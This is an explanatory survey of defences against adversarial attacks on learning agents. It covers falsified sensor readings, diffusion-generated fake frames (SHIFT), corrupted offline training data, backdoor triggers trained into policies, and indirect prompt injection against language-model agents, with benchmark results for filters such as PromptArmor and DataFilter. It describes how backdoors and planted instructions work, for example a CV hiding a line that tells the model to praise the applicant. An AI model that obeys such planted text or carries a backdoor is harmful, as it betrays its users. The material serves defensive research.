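Neither part was enough on its own in Gridworld. With the worst-case choice alone, the candidates were random positions within ε of the reading, so the agent had to guard against dangers in places it could not have reached. With the predicted state alone, an ordinary DQN relied on a single guess and had no protection when that guess was wrong. In Pong, by contrast, diffusion repair accounted for almost all of DP-DQN's gain. The candidates in Gridworld are different positions, and the best action can depend on which one is right.

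BP-DQN also did well against PA-AD, the learned attack from the Pong tests. Its advantage was much less clear against MinBest, which is designed to make the agent less likely to take its best action.

| Average reward in Gridworld, ε = 0.5 | No attack | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 156.5 | −53 | 98.2 | −35.9 |
| SA-DQN | 20.8 | −100 | −100 | −67.8 |
| WocaR-DQN | −63 | −63.2 | −63.2 | −63.2 |
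| BP-DQN | 163 | 176 | 114 | 177.2 |

Under MinBest, the ordinary DQN and BP-DQN both had standard deviations above 100, so ten runs are too few to tell them apart.

SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN, which train the agent to tolerate false readings, did worse than the ordinary DQN even without an attack. Sun and Zheng suspect this is partly because these methods choose actions from true states during training but from false ones during the test. Tolerance is also hard to learn in this environment, because a small difference in position near a wall or a bomb can require a different action.

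BP-DQN normally trains in an environment without a real attacker. Sun and Zheng also tried training the agent under attack, with only the particle filter's 30 runs attack-free. In Gridworld, the average reward fell from 176 to 56 under PGD and from 177.2 to 13.1 under PA-AD, though they describe the drop from training under attack as small.

### Comparing sensors that measure the same thing

The belief set is useful only if ε is fairly small. If an attacker can make a sensor report anything, the defender can't use that sensor's readings to rule out any state. But the attacker may not control every sensor, and the defender can compare them.

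Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many falsified sensors a defender can tolerate. They consider a system whose state x, a list of numbers, changes according to a fixed linear rule:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

The matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and C describes how each sensor's reading depends on the state. The sensors report y(t), which includes an error e(t) added by the attacker. This error can be any size for the sensors the attacker controls and is zero for the others. The defender knows A and C but not which sensors the attacker controls. Adding control actions that the defender knows, such as steering commands, does not change the results.

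Suppose the attacker controls at most q sensors, and they stay the same throughout. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the defender can always recover the true state from T rounds of readings if, and only if, every nonzero z satisfies

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q

Here z is the difference between two possible starting states, and supp is the set of sensors on which that difference would show. So any two distinct starting states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors at some point during the T rounds.

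#### An example with five sensors

Suppose five sensors measure a stationary robot's distance from a wall. A different distance would change all five readings. The condition for correcting q false sensors is therefore 5 > 2q, so the defender can correct two but not three.

If the true distance is 4 metres and the attacker makes two of five sensors report 7, the readings are 4, 4, 4, 7 and 7. If the attacker can control at most two sensors, the distance cannot be 7, because three readings would then be false. If the attacker controls three sensors, the readings could be 4, 4, 7, 7 and 7. A defender who allows for only two false sensors will then conclude that the distance is 7, while one who allows for three cannot rule out either distance.

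Recovery fails once the attacker can falsify half of the relevant sensors. If four sensors measure the same distance, readings of 4, 4, 7 and 7 could mean that the distance is 4 and the last two readings are false, or that it is 7 and the first two are false. The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose the attacker can falsify up to q sensors, and two states differ on at most 2q sensors. The attacker can divide those sensors into two groups of at most q. Falsifying one group in the first state can produce the same readings as falsifying the other group in the second, so no analysis of the readings can distinguish the two states.

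Only some of the sensors may help distinguish two states. Suppose the robot is now moving, and three of its five sensors measure position while two measure speed. In the first round of readings, two states with the same position but different speeds differ only on the two speed sensors, so the defender cannot correct even one false sensor. One step later, the positions differ too, so the position sensors also provide evidence about speed. But two states with the same speed and different positions will only ever differ on the three position sensors. Correcting q false sensors therefore requires 3 > 2q, so the defender can correct one after two rounds. Adding two more position sensors would raise this limit to two, but adding speed sensors would not raise it.

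#### From the theorem to a working system

A defender could find the false sensors by testing every group that the attacker might control, but the number of groups grows from 10 with two false sensors among five to more than 75 million with five among 100. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster algorithm based on compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing signals in which most values are zero. It suits this problem because the attacker's changes are zero for most sensors.

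They also proved that the designer can make a system more resilient by changing how its controller responds to the state. This changes A, which can make differences between states show up on more sensors. Another result is that, in these linear systems, if a controller can keep the state stable while an attacker falsifies some of the sensors, a defender can recover the true state from the same readings.

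The theorem assumes noise-free sensors and a linear system. Real sensors are noisy, so even accurate ones never agree exactly, and an attacker can hide small changes among the normal errors. The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, which is easier to justify because, as Fawzi and colleagues point out, taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state.

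The sensors must also be separate enough that the attacker cannot falsify them all. The thousands of pixels in a camera image don't count as spare sensors, because an attacker who can replace the image controls every pixel.

### False readings that could be true

An attacker can always avoid detection by showing the agent exactly what it would have seen in a different possible situation. A detector or denoiser then receives the same readings whether that situation is real or faked, so it must respond the same way to both. A larger neural network or more training data cannot remove this limit. Knowing which situations are common may not help either. Most pedestrian crossings are empty most of the time, so a detector or denoiser that relied on this knowledge would favour an image from which the attacker had removed a pedestrian.

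Illusory attacks, an earlier method, come close to this limit by giving the whole sequence of false readings the same probability distribution as true ones. They do not scale to images, according to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces the SHIFT attack to fill this gap. Sun and Zheng had called for research on such attacks in 2024 and developed SHIFT with two colleagues the following year.

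SHIFT uses a diffusion model to produce realistic frames that lead the agent to choose harmful actions. The paper illustrates its two versions with a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. SHIFT-O bases each false frame on what has really happened, so the car sees the same street without the pedestrian. SHIFT-I bases each false frame on the frames the agent has already seen, gradually creating an imaginary journey in which the car has passed the crossing.

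The table shows average rewards when SHIFT falsified every frame. DP-DQN and DMBP are the two diffusion defences from the previous section. Doom is a shooting game, and AirSim is a driving simulator.

| Environment | No defence, no attack | DP-DQN, SHIFT-O | DMBP, SHIFT-O | DP-DQN, SHIFT-I | DMBP, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.6 | −14.0 | −21.0 | −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 | 10.6 | 19.2 |
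| Doom | 75.4 | −116.4 | −184.8 | −303.0 | −302.0 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 4.8 | 6.2 |

DP-DQN collapsed here even though it had kept almost its full Pong score against large pixel changes. The Freeway scores make both defences look more effective than they were. Sun and Zheng found that an agent that always moves forward, whatever it sees, scores about 21. Both defences scored only slightly above this under SHIFT-O and below it under SHIFT-I.

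DMBP, which also uses earlier frames, did better than DP-DQN in Pong under SHIFT-O and in Freeway under SHIFT-I, but its score never came close to the score without an attack. DMBP received only the last four frames in these tests, so they do not show how much a longer memory would help.

#### How much a few true frames help

The paper also varied how often SHIFT attacks. Between attacks, SHIFT-O lets the agent see the true frame. SHIFT-I keeps showing imaginary frames but stops steering them towards harmful actions. The table shows DMBP's average rewards.

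| Share of steps attacked | Pong, SHIFT-O | Doom, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Doom, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.6 | 71.4 | −20.4 | −101.6 |
| 25% | −9.8 | 65.4 | −20.2 | −256.2 |
| 50% | −12.6 | 65.2 | −20.6 | −239.8 |
| 100% | −14.0 | −184.8 | −20.6 | −302.0 |

In Doom, the defended agent kept most of its reward under SHIFT-O when half of the frames were true, but did badly when none were. Under SHIFT-I, where it never saw a true frame once the imaginary sequence began, it did badly even with attacks at only 15% of the steps. In Pong, however, SHIFT-O did serious damage with attacks at 15% of the steps, even though the agent still saw true frames, perhaps because the attacker chose the steps at which the agent's action mattered most.

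#### What an attacker has to give up

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* describes a trade-off between an attacker's three aims. The false reading should differ in meaning from the true one, so that it matches a different possible state. It should also plausibly continue what the agent has already seen, and stay close to the true reading in case the agent has other information about its surroundings.

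| Attack | Changes the meaning | Fits earlier readings | Stays close to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | No | Yes | Yes |
| SHIFT-O | Yes | Imperfectly | Yes |
| SHIFT-I | Yes | Yes | No |

The trade-off suggests a different defence against each attack. A denoiser can remove small pixel changes. A defender might catch SHIFT-O by noticing that a pedestrian has vanished, and SHIFT-I by getting one true reading before the harm is done. But the trade-off is based on existing attacks and has not been proved, and the paper leaves open whether a new attack could do better on all three counts.

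Sudden disappearances were also hard to detect. In Freeway, the paper tested two detectors that measure how much each frame differs from the one before. They flagged every attack that changed pixels by up to 15/255 but missed both versions of SHIFT. A third detector, designed to recognise images made by diffusion models, flagged more than 95% of ordinary generated frames in Pong and Freeway but less than 5% of SHIFT's.

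None of these detectors takes the agent's actions into account, and a defender might detect more attacks by doing so. SHIFT-I does not use the agent's latest action when it generates a frame, so the frame may show the result of a different action. In Pong, for example, the agent might move its paddle up and then see a frame in which it has moved down. An exact belief set would exclude such a frame, because the set contains only states that the agent could have reached with its actual action. An attacker who knew about this check could generate frames consistent with the action, but would then have fewer false frames to choose from.

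SHIFT also requires the attacker to know the true state at every step and have access to the agent's policy. Generating a false frame takes about 0.2 seconds. The paper describes this as fast enough for real-time attacks, but it allows only about five frames per second, while a Pong agent makes about 15 decisions per second at normal speed. Faster hardware or a faster diffusion model could generate frames quickly enough.

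### Recovering readings in simulated driving

The paper also tested DMBP in Highway, a driving simulator with continuous actions. The ordinary attack in the table makes small changes to the readings, chosen to alter the agent's action as much as possible.

| Average reward in Highway | No defence | DMBP |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 23.3 | 22.5 |
| Ordinary attack | 2.7 | 16.8 |
| SHIFT-O at a quarter of the steps | 13.7 | 15.4 |
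| SHIFT-O at every step | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| SHIFT-I at a quarter of the steps | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| SHIFT-I at every step | 0.8 | 2.5 |

Under the ordinary attack, the defended agent kept about 75% of the reward it earned without an attack, but it kept only about 20% when SHIFT-O falsified every reading.

Better methods of removing noise may not close this gap. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) presents CaDiff, which infers the true state from noisy and incomplete readings. CaDiff treats the errors in a reading as a few steps of random noise, and repairs the reading by removing more noise than it adds. Across six simulated robot tasks, agents with CaDiff earned at least 14% more reward than those with the other methods tested. However, when SHIFT removes a pedestrian from a frame, the change is not random noise, so these results do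 not show that CaDiff would restore the pedestrian.

A second sensor could reveal the pedestrian if the attacker doesn't control it. Suppose the car also has a radar, which reports an obstacle while the camera shows an empty crossing. The disagreement means that one of the two is wrong, but it doesn't reveal which one. Under the condition proved by Fawzi and colleagues, correcting one false sensor requires at least three sensors that would each detect the pedestrian when working correctly. With only two, the car cannot recover the true state, but it can slow down until it has better evidence. Braking for every disagreement would also make it stop for ordinary radar errors, and sudden stops can cause accidents.

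## Repairing corrupted training records and trained-in triggers

A deployed agent has to act at once, so its defender can only use readings that have already arrived. In offline reinforcement learning, agents such as those that DMBP protects learn only from stored records. If an attacker has falsified some of those records, the defender can spend hours repairing them and can also use the readings that came after a false one.

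Suppose a robot's stored positions are 2.0, 2.5, 3.9, 3.5 and 4.0. The later readings suggest that the true third position was about 3.0. A defender deciding at the third step could not tell whether the reading was false or the robot had slid forward.

Repair matters because each record contains both a current reading and the next one, so one false reading damages two records. If an attacker falsifies 30% of the readings at random, about 51% of the records contain at least one false reading (1 − 0.7²).

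### Replacing entries that a sequence model finds unlikely

*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang et al., 2024) introduces the Robust Decision Transformer (RDT), an extension of the Decision Transformer (DT). DT treats a run as a sequence, much as a language model treats text. Each step contains the reading, the action and the total reward still to come, and DT learns to predict the next action from up to 20 steps. Because DT doesn't learn Q-values, a false reading cannot distort the value of one state and, through it, the values of others.

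RDT predicts rewards as well as actions, and uses its predictions to correct the dataset:

1. Train the model for 50 rounds of 1,000 updates each.
2. Measure the distance δ between each recorded action and the model's prediction.
3. Calculate z = (δ − μ)/σ, where μ is the average distance and σ is its standard deviation.
4. If z is above a threshold, usually 5 or 6, permanently replace the recorded action with the predicted one.
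5. Correct the rewards in the same way, recalculate the totals, and continue training.

For example, if μ is 0.10 and σ is 0.05, RDT replaces an action at a distance of 0.45 (z = 7) and keeps one at 0.25 (z = 3).

Correction starts late because the model's early predictions are poor. By round 50, 80% to 90% of the actions the model flagged were false, and the rest were true actions that RDT would overwrite. The inversion defence also relies on a model that is still learning, but starts repairing immediately.

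RDT has two other protections. It randomly switches off parts of the model's internal representation during training, so that the model doesn't depend too much on any one input. It also gives less weight to entries far from the prediction, using the weight exp(−βδ²), where δ is the distance. With β = 1, an entry at a distance of 0.5 has a weight of 0.78, and one at a distance of 2 has a weight of 0.02.

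Xu and colleagues tested RDT on simulated walking robots, a robot in a kitchen and a robot hand, mostly with small datasets. They falsified 30% of the readings, actions or rewards. In the random attack, they shifted each number in a reading or action by up to one standard deviation and replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30. In the adversarial attack, they chose shifts within the same limit to lower the expected reward, and reversed the sign of the rewards. In the table, 0 is roughly the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert.

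| Entries falsified | Random, DT | Random, RDT | Adversarial, DT | Adversarial, RDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 46.0 | 53.6 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| Actions | 38.5 | 56.3 | 22.1 | 45.3 |
| Rewards | 50.9 | 63.5 | 54.7 | 61.5 |

RDT does not correct readings, so the gains in the first row do not come from correction. When Xu and colleagues tried correcting them, the scores fell. A kitchen reading has 60 numbers and an action has only nine, so readings are harder to predict, and the corrupted data made the predictions worse.

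For actions and rewards, the table shows the combined effect of all the changes. Graphs in the paper show that correction alone helped, but the weighting seems to have contributed the most. The tests favoured the defender because RDT corrected actions only when the actions were false and rewards only when the rewards were false. A real defender may not know which entries the attacker changed.

### Finding the clean readings in a mixed dataset

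*ADG* (2025) presents a method that does repair readings. It uses diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise, but it has no separate set of clean data to train them on. If a diffusion model trains on the mixed dataset in the usual way, it soon learns to treat the false readings as normal. ADG avoids this by first hiding the attacker's changes under much larger random noise:

1. Add enough noise to every reading to hide most of the difference between true and false ones. Train a first diffusion model, the detector, only at this noise level and above.
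2. Give the detector the original readings, without the added noise, in windows of 11 steps. Record how much noise it estimates in the middle reading of each window.
3. Rescale these estimates to run from 0 to 1, and flag every reading above 0.20.
4. Train a second diffusion model, the denoiser, on the readings that passed.
5. Use the denoiser to repair the flagged readings, and put them back in the dataset.

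The amount of noise in step 1 is a compromise. With too little, the detector learns the false readings. With too much, it can no longer tell them apart. The paper measures how clearly a false reading stands out by the ratio

ι²A / [(1−A)σ²]

where ι is the size of the corruption, σ is the detector's typical error, and A is the quantity from the diffusion formulas that shrinks as noise is added. If ι and σ are both 1, the ratio is 9 when A is 0.9 but only 1 when A is 0.5. Of the three noise levels tested, the middle one missed the fewest false readings.

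The table shows average scores on 12 tasks when attacks like those used to test RDT falsified 30% of the readings. CQL and IQL learn Q-values, and RIQL is a version of IQL designed for corrupted data.

| Learning method | Random, no repair | Random, ADG | Adversarial, no repair | Adversarial, ADG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 | 15.4 | 12.2 | 14.0 |
| IQL | 24.9 | 37.4 | 32.2 | 37.9 |
| RIQL | 24.7 | 40.2 | 31.1 | 39.4 |
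| DT | 45.0 | 58.3 | 46.2 | 60.4 |
| RDT | 51.9 | 57.8 | 51.3 | 57.6 |

Once the data had been repaired, the ordinary DT did at least as well as RDT, so RDT's extra protections added little.

ADG succeeds with readings where RDT failed, probably because it uses more information. RDT predicts an entry from the steps before it, whereas ADG also uses the five steps after it and starts from the false reading, which is still partly right. When the researchers reduced the window to a single step, both detection and repair became much worse.

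#### Why deleting false readings is not enough

Deleting the flagged readings instead of repairing them did not consistently help in the tests with IQL and RIQL. The repaired dataset gave better results even when the researchers used their knowledge of the attack to delete every false reading that the detector had missed. Deletion shrinks the dataset and breaks up the runs, which especially harms methods such as DT that learn from sequences.

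The threshold matters too, because any false readings that pass it enter the denoiser's training data. The researchers compared the repaired data with the originals, which a real defender does not have, and found that 0.20 worked best on one of the walking tasks. However, moderate changes to the threshold made little difference to the denoiser. The whole repair took 0.78 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.22 hours to train DT and 3.90 to train IQL.

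#### Attacks that ADG may miss

ADG's mathematical analysis assumes that the corruption is Gaussian noise, so it does not cover an attacker who chooses each change. The adversarial tests partly fill this gap, but their attacker computed the changes against an IQL agent without accounting for ADG. The tests also corrupted randomly chosen steps, so most false readings had true ones nearby. An attacker who falsified a long stretch of a run, with each false reading following smoothly from the last, would leave the detector with much less evidence.

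### Patterns that switch on bad behaviour

An attacker may also train a backdoor into the agent, so that it performs well except when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears. During training, the attacker adds the trigger to some of the agent's observations and gives the agent a high reward for taking a wrong action in response. For example, a car might learn to ignore stop signs whenever it sees a certain sticker.

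The defender has often obtained a finished policy from another organisation and cannot inspect its training. Ordinary tests won't reveal a backdoor, because the trigger never appears in them. More training in a clean environment doesn't remove it either, for the same reason. In *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an agent with a backdoor scored 298 in the Atari game Breakout, but only 8 when the trigger was present. After extra training without the trigger, it still scored only about 11 with it.

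### Projecting readings onto the clean subspace

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy alone and remove the trigger from each reading. Their method relies on the fact that clean readings usually vary in only some of the ways that are mathematically possible:

1. Run the agent in an environment without triggers and record its readings.
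2. Calculate how the numbers in these readings vary together, and find the main directions of variation. These directions define the clean subspace E.
3. After deployment, replace each reading with the nearest point in E before the agent sees it. This is called projection.

Suppose a reading has three pixels, and the third is always black (0) in normal play. E then contains every reading whose third pixel is 0. If the true reading is (0.4, 0.7, 0) and the trigger brightens the third pixel, the agent receives (0.4, 0.7, 0.9). Projection resets the third pixel to 0, which restores the true reading exactly.

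Given enough clean readings, the agent is guaranteed to perform nearly as well with the trigger present as it should without it, provided the trigger lies entirely outside E. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies a similar defence to programs that control mobile phone networks. Its own guarantee also requires that the average size of a reading with the trigger be at most some number B, and that the policy's output change at most L times as much as its input.

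A short calculation shows why these conditions help. Let s be the true reading, t the trigger, P the exact projection onto E and P̂ the defender's estimate of it. Since P(s + t) = s, the error in the repaired reading is

P̂(s + t) − s = (P̂ − P)(s + t)

The average size of this error is at most ‖P̂ − P‖ × B, so it changes the policy's output by at most L × ‖P̂ − P‖ × B on average. More clean readings bring P̂ closer to P and lower this limit. *ORAN-DEFEND* uses 2,048 clean readings by default and reports full recovery with as few as eight, but its attacker uses only triggers outside E.

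#### A trigger that looks normal

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested what happens when the trigger does not lie outside E. They used Breakout, a game in which the player knocks tiles out of a wall. Projection removed a white square in the corner of the screen, the kind of trigger that Bharti and colleagues used. It failed when the trigger was a missing tile that left the wall looking plausible but in an arrangement the game's rules would not produce.

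Projection fails here because tiles disappear during normal play, and the clean subspace has to allow for that. In the three-pixel example, an attacker could use a black second pixel as the trigger. Projection would leave (0.4, 0, 0) unchanged because it is already in E. Although a subspace can exclude changes to a pixel that stays constant in normal play, it can't exclude every unusual combination of ordinary changes.

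Changing the number of dimensions in the subspace did not solve the problem. The method also took several days to run, which was longer than it took to train the agent.

Vyas and colleagues suggest monitoring activity inside the policy's neural network instead. They trained an agent to cross a small grid with strips of lava, where the trigger was a cross-shaped arrangement of lava squares. A detector trained only on clean runs caught up to 92% of the runs containing the trigger, with false alarms in 3% of clean runs. The detector does not repair the observation, so the agent needs a safe response to an alarm, such as handing control to a person.

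### Reconstructing the trigger and retraining the agent

BIRD repairs the policy rather than the reading. It exploits a side effect of the attack: because the agent received high rewards for obeying the trigger, its value network, which estimates future reward, also gives high estimates when the trigger is present. The defence has three stages:

1. **Reconstruct the trigger.** Search for a change to the readings that makes the value estimates as high as possible. Penalise large or scattered changes, because attackers usually use small, solid patches.
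2. **Check for a backdoor.** Run the agent in a clean environment with and without the reconstructed trigger. Divide the change in its actual reward by the largest possible difference in reward. If the result is −0.9 or lower, conclude that the policy has a backdoor.
3. **Remove it.** Find the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger, and reset their weights to zero. Then retrain the agent with this trigger present and the correct rewards, while keeping its behaviour on clean readings close to the original.

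For example, if the reconstructed trigger cuts a score from 300 to 15 and the largest possible difference is 300, the result is −0.95, which indicates a backdoor. In a clean policy, a change that raises the value estimates should improve the agent's actual reward or leave it about the same.

The reconstructed trigger often differs from the real one, so retraining alone may not remove the backdoor. Resetting neurons helps because the real and reconstructed triggers activate many of the same ones. In a team combat game, the repaired agents won 90.7% of games with the real trigger present, but only 6.7% if the defender skipped the reset.

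The table compares BIRD with projection in four Atari games. The trigger, when present, appeared in every reading.

| Game | No trigger, no defence | No trigger, projection | No trigger, BIRD | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, projection | Trigger, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 142 | 320 | 8 | 140 | 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 238 | 529 | 19 | 325 | 543 |
| Qbert | 13,488 | 4,941 | 13,389 | 150 | 6,180 | 12,694 |
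| Seaquest | 1,719 | 932 | 1,741 | 146 | 853 | 1,686 |

Projection roughly halved the Breakout score when there was no trigger. Chen and colleagues suspect that it altered true readings that did not fit the estimated subspace. But Vyas and colleagues found that projection could preserve the agent's performance in the same game when they used 32,768 clean readings and kept 20,000 dimensions. How much projection lowers the score therefore seems to depend heavily on the settings, and the comparison may overstate BIRD's advantage.

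BIRD detected backdoors less consistently than it repaired them. Chen and colleagues tested detection on ten policies per task, half of them with backdoors, and scored it with F1, which is 1 when there are no errors. BIRD scored 0.909 in Qbert, which corresponds to wrongly flagging one clean policy. It scored 0.667 in a two-player game where the opponent's movements were the trigger, which means it misjudged at least three of the ten policies. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) had already proposed a method for such games that searches for the opponent's trigger movements and then trains the agent to ignore them.

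Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who limited the size of the policy's weights so that the backdoor would not depend on a few very active neurons. In Space Invaders, BIRD still raised the score with the trigger present from 170 to 512. They did not test a trigger like the missing tile. BIRD might find one, because its search does not require the trigger to lie outside the clean subspace, but a trigger made of several scattered changes would conflict with the penalties in the first stage.

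### What the defender needs to have

All these defences need some source of information that the attacker has not corrupted.

| Defence | What it needs |
|---|---|
| RDT | Enough true entries to learn from, and knowledge of whether the actions or the rewards are false |
| ADG | Enough true readings in the dataset, and runs in which one step follows smoothly from the last |
| Projection | Readings recorded without the trigger |
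| Monitoring the network's activity | Clean runs and access to the inside of the policy network |
| BIRD | A clean environment with correct rewards, the agent's value network, and the means to retrain the agent |

A supposedly clean source may contain the attack. If the trigger appears often enough in the readings used for projection, it becomes part of the subspace treated as clean, and the defence preserves it. BIRD's value network usually comes from whoever supplied the policy, and Chen and colleagues discuss the possibility that an attacker could replace it with a harmless one that reveals nothing about the trigger.

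Defences against test-time attacks can fail for the same reason. Xu and colleagues trained several agents on corrupted data and then perturbed their observations during testing. RORL, which is designed to withstand such perturbations, failed because its training data was corrupted, while RDT still performed well.

Defenders can get clean data more easily in some settings than in others. A phone company can run a control program in a closed test cell before connecting it to the network, as *ORAN-DEFEND* suggests. Someone who buys a self-driving car has no comparable way to test it and usually can't retrain it.

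## Removing injected text from what a language-model agent reads

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions such as searching the web or making a payment. The web pages, emails and tool results that the agent retrieves are observations, because they describe its surroundings and affect its next action. An attacker who can write part of that text can therefore falsify what the agent observes. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in the text, and the model may follow it as if it came from the user.

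*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer who asks a model to summarise the strengths and weaknesses in an applicant's CV. The applicant has added a sentence, perhaps in white letters on a white background, telling the model to call them the best fit for the job. The model receives the employer's request and the CV as one stretch of text, so it may obey the applicant instead of the employer.

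Text has no natural equivalent of ε, the limit on how far an attacker can shift a sensor reading. A defender could count the changed characters, but the count is a poor measure of harm. One altered digit in an account number can send a payment to a thief, while a long planted advertisement may have no effect. A planted instruction can also be as fluent as the text around it, so there may be no noise for a denoiser to detect.

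Repair is simpler in one respect, because if the attacker has only added text, the defender can restore the original by deleting the addition. In a document of 20 sentences, there are 210 ways to delete one unbroken run of sentences, so the belief set has 211 members, including the unchanged document. The hard part is choosing among them. Deletion also cannot restore any original text that the attacker has replaced.

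### Deleting suspicious sentences from a document

In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a simple case in which a model answers a question from a single document. They planted instructions that served phishing, advertising or propaganda, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained a telltale phrase, such as the attacker's link.

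Their defence begins with a small classifier that labels each document as clean or injected. If it raises an alarm, the defender uses one of two methods to remove the injection:

- **Segmentation** splits the document into sentences, runs the classifier on each one, and joins the sentences that pass.
- **Extraction** uses a second model, trained to copy out the planted instruction. The defender then deletes the longest stretch of text that appears in both the copy and the document. If the copy has one wrong word in the middle, this deletes only the longer of the two matching parts.

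The table shows how often attacks on the model Llama 3 8B succeeded. Each figure is an average over five types of attack, calculated from the paper's results.

| Position of the planted text | No defence | Segmentation | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 28.7% | 1.6% | 6.9% |
| Middle | 22.9% | 0.1% | 9.0% |
| End | 68.8% | 4.2% | 1.3% |

Extraction worked best when the injected text was at the end of the document, where undefended attacks succeeded most often. But the defence did worse than average in some cases. One type of attack still succeeded in 14.4% of attempts after segmentation when the injected text was at the end. Chen and colleagues had trained their models only on plainly worded injections, and the defence generalised poorly to this type.

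Without an attack, the model answered 77.8% of the questions correctly with no defence, 78.0% with segmentation and 77.8% with extraction. For two other models, neither method changed accuracy by more than 0.11 percentage points, or about one question in 900.

The loss was this small even though the classifier often raised false alarms on unfamiliar material. After training on passages from one question-answering dataset, SQuAD, it flagged none of the clean documents from that dataset but 12.4% of those from another, TriviaQA, whose text is less fluent. Chen and colleagues found that the deletions rarely removed essential information. Blocking the whole document after each false alarm would have caused a larger loss. Deletions could do more harm when an agent has to pay a list of bills, because it needs every line, while answering a question often takes only a single fact.

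### Asking a model to find the injection

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, showed that a defender can use an existing language model as the filter, without training one. PromptArmor works as follows:

1. Before the agent reads a new piece of text, send the text to a "guardrail" model.
2. Ask the guardrail whether the text contains an injection and, if so, to copy it out.
3. Turn the words of the copy into a search pattern that allows other characters between them, because the guardrail may change the spacing or punctuation.
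4. Delete the matching text and give the agent the rest.

The loose matching in step 3 could also delete legitimate text. Suppose an email begins "Send the invoice by Friday" and the planted sentence further down is "Send the file to this address". If the pattern allows gaps of any length, the match can start at the first "Send" and run to the end of the planted sentence.

Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which simulated agents handle banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, which the researchers combined with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. In the table, an attack counts as successful if any of four types of injection achieved the attacker's goal. The other columns are averages over the four types.

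| Guardrail model | False alarms | Missed attacks | Attack success | Task success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.47% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0% | 72.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.08% | 76.4% |

The agents themselves ran on GPT-4.1, so the same model that followed many of the planted instructions could find them when Shi and colleagues prompted it to.

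A weak guardrail can be worse for the user's task than no guardrail. With GPT-3.5 as the guardrail, agents under attack completed fewer tasks than they did with no defence. GPT-3.5 could not interpret the term "prompt injection" without a definition, and it missed 60% of the attacks. Adding a definition cut the missed attacks to 15.7% but raised false alarms from 0.06% to 11.2%.

Accuracy also depended on model size. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of clean texts when it answered directly and missed 76% of attacks when it reasoned first. The 32-billion-parameter model made almost no errors either way.

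### Training a filter on simulated injections

Shi and colleagues do not report how many tasks the agents completed without an attack. Wang and colleagues measured this for PromptArmor and for their own defence, DataFilter. DataFilter is a language model with 8 billion parameters that they trained to copy text but leave out the injections.

The filter needs the user's request as input, because many instructions in ordinary text are harmless. AgentDojo, for example, includes an email that lists tasks for the week. An agent asked to work through that list can't do so if the filter deletes every command.

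Wang and colleagues trained the filter in four steps:

1. Take about 19,000 examples, each with a request u and some accompanying text. Include every example once without changes, so that the filter learns to leave clean text alone.
2. Make three more copies of each example, and plant an instruction from another example in each copy. Put it at the start in 20% of cases, at the end in 20% and at a random position in the rest.
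3. In 35% of these copies, cut off some or all of the original text before planting the instruction. This discourages the filter from inventing an ending for text that stops abruptly, which early versions did.
4. Train the filter to produce the text without the planted instruction, by making −log p(x_clean | u, x) as small as possible. Here x is the text the filter receives, x_clean is the correct output, and p is the probability that the filter gives to that output.

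Tools often return data in a fixed format with labelled fields. Filtering everything at once can break that format, so the defender filters each field separately and then reassembles the output.

The table compares the two defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o agents. Each attack success figure is the highest among four types of injection.

| Defence | Attack success | Task success without an attack |
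|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 81.4% |
| PromptArmor | 2.5% | 72.2% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 79.4% |

Out of 97 tasks, these success rates correspond to 79 completed with no defence, 70 with PromptArmor and 77 with DataFilter. The two-task drop with DataFilter could easily be due to chance, since GPT-4o does not always give the same answer to the same input. PromptArmor's drop of nine is harder to attribute to chance, and Wang and colleagues say that PromptArmor sometimes removed harmless content.

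The comparison may be unfair to PromptArmor, because its code was not available and Wang and colleagues wrote their own version, changing the question put to the guardrail. The loss is also larger than Shi and colleagues' false-alarm rate suggests. If an agent read ten texts per task and failed whenever there was a false alarm, a rate of 0.56% would make it fail about 5.5% of the tasks (1 − 0.9944¹⁰), or about five out of 97.

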